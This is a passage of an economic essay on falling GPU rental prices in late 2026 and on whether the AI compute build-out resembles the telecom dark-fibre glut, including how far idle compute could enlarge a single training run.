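On 30 November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply", using "overhang" in its business sense. According to 财联社's account of the report, rents on multi-year contracts for some advanced chips had fallen 30% to 40% within a few weeks. The account attributes this to new American export controls, which had left extra chips in the American market, and to higher financing costs and delays in building data centres, which had cooled demand.

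SemiAnalysis puts more weight on new supply. 华尔街见闻 reports that the export rules freed about 300 megawatts of capacity, roughly as much as Colossus 1 uses, while Nvidia and its partners are bringing more than 600 megawatts to market, mostly for rentals of one to three years. SpaceX is building another 3 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for B300s and GB300s fell 10% in November. It interprets the lower rent as the price at which a larger market clears, not as a sign of weak demand. Buyers can now book as many as 20,000 GB300s from February 2027.

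Rents for B200s, H100s and H200s rose in the week to 28 November, while those for B300s fell again, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Even at their low point a few days earlier, B200 rents were 48% higher than in late August.

Owners cut prices quickly, and SpaceX looked for new tenants months before the old one was due to leave, which is roughly what should happen in a market that clears. If only supply had changed, the 24% fall in B300 rents would mean that users had taken 32% more of these chips at e = 1, or 15% more at e = 0.5. But demand changed too, and some of the fall probably reflects the chips expected in 2027. Some chips also weren't used immediately, as 快科技 mentions many idle GB300s that are not yet in service, including racks that Amazon bought for $5 billion. The episode provides no evidence about the cost of buying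 chips back, because pretraining hadn't stalled and no developer had tried to recover a surplus that others had absorbed.

### "No dark GPUs"

Investors who fear a glut of accelerators often point to the fibre-optic cable that telecoms companies laid during the internet boom. Alderson, in *Are we really repeating the telecoms crash with AI datacenters?*, estimates that they spent about $2 trillion between 1995 and 2000 on 80 to 90 million miles of fibre, of which only 2.7% was in use by 2002. Divergent Compute's *Dark Fiber, Again* puts spending by American carriers alone at more than $500 billion, most of it borrowed. The carriers relied on a forecast that internet traffic would keep doubling every hundred days, or grow nearly 13-fold a year. The unused cable became known as dark fibre, because no light passed through it.

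Gavin Baker, who manages the investment firm Atreides, argued in *Is there an AI bubble?* (Baker and George, 2025) that there are no dark GPUs today. He was speaking with David George of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which republished the conversation in July 2026 as *Is AI a Bubble?* (Baker and George, 2026), with a summary that describes the AI boom as fundamentally different from the internet bubble.

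This has some force as an argument against a glut. If customers start using nearly every GPU soon after it is installed, the industry hasn't built as far ahead of demand as the carriers did. But owners can also keep their chips busy by renting them out at a loss. If a chip costs $3 an hour to buy and run over its life, and its owner can rent it out for only $1, the chip is in use but the owner loses $2 an hour. Rents and profits are therefore better evidence about a glut than the number of unused chips. That month, Divergent Compute also reported that a large data centre company planned to sell its excess AI compute, which would put those chips to use but wouldn't show that buying them had been wise.

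The argument has very little bearing on a hardware overhang. Carriers were using 2.7% of the fibre, so lighting the rest would have multiplied the amount in use by about 37. A developer that keeps every chip busy but gives only 5% of them to its largest training run, as OpenAI may have done in 2025, can make that run 20 times as large by giving it the rest. That is more than half the increase available to the carriers. The main difference is that the developer has to interrupt other work, while the carriers only had to add equipment at the ends of unused cables.

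A fibre cable can also lie unpowered in the ground for ten years and still be useful, whereas a ten-year-old accelerator would be far slower than a new one. If a training breakthrough is several years away, a market that keeps chips in use and generates enough revenue to replace them will probably leave more compute for it than a warehouse full of unused chips.
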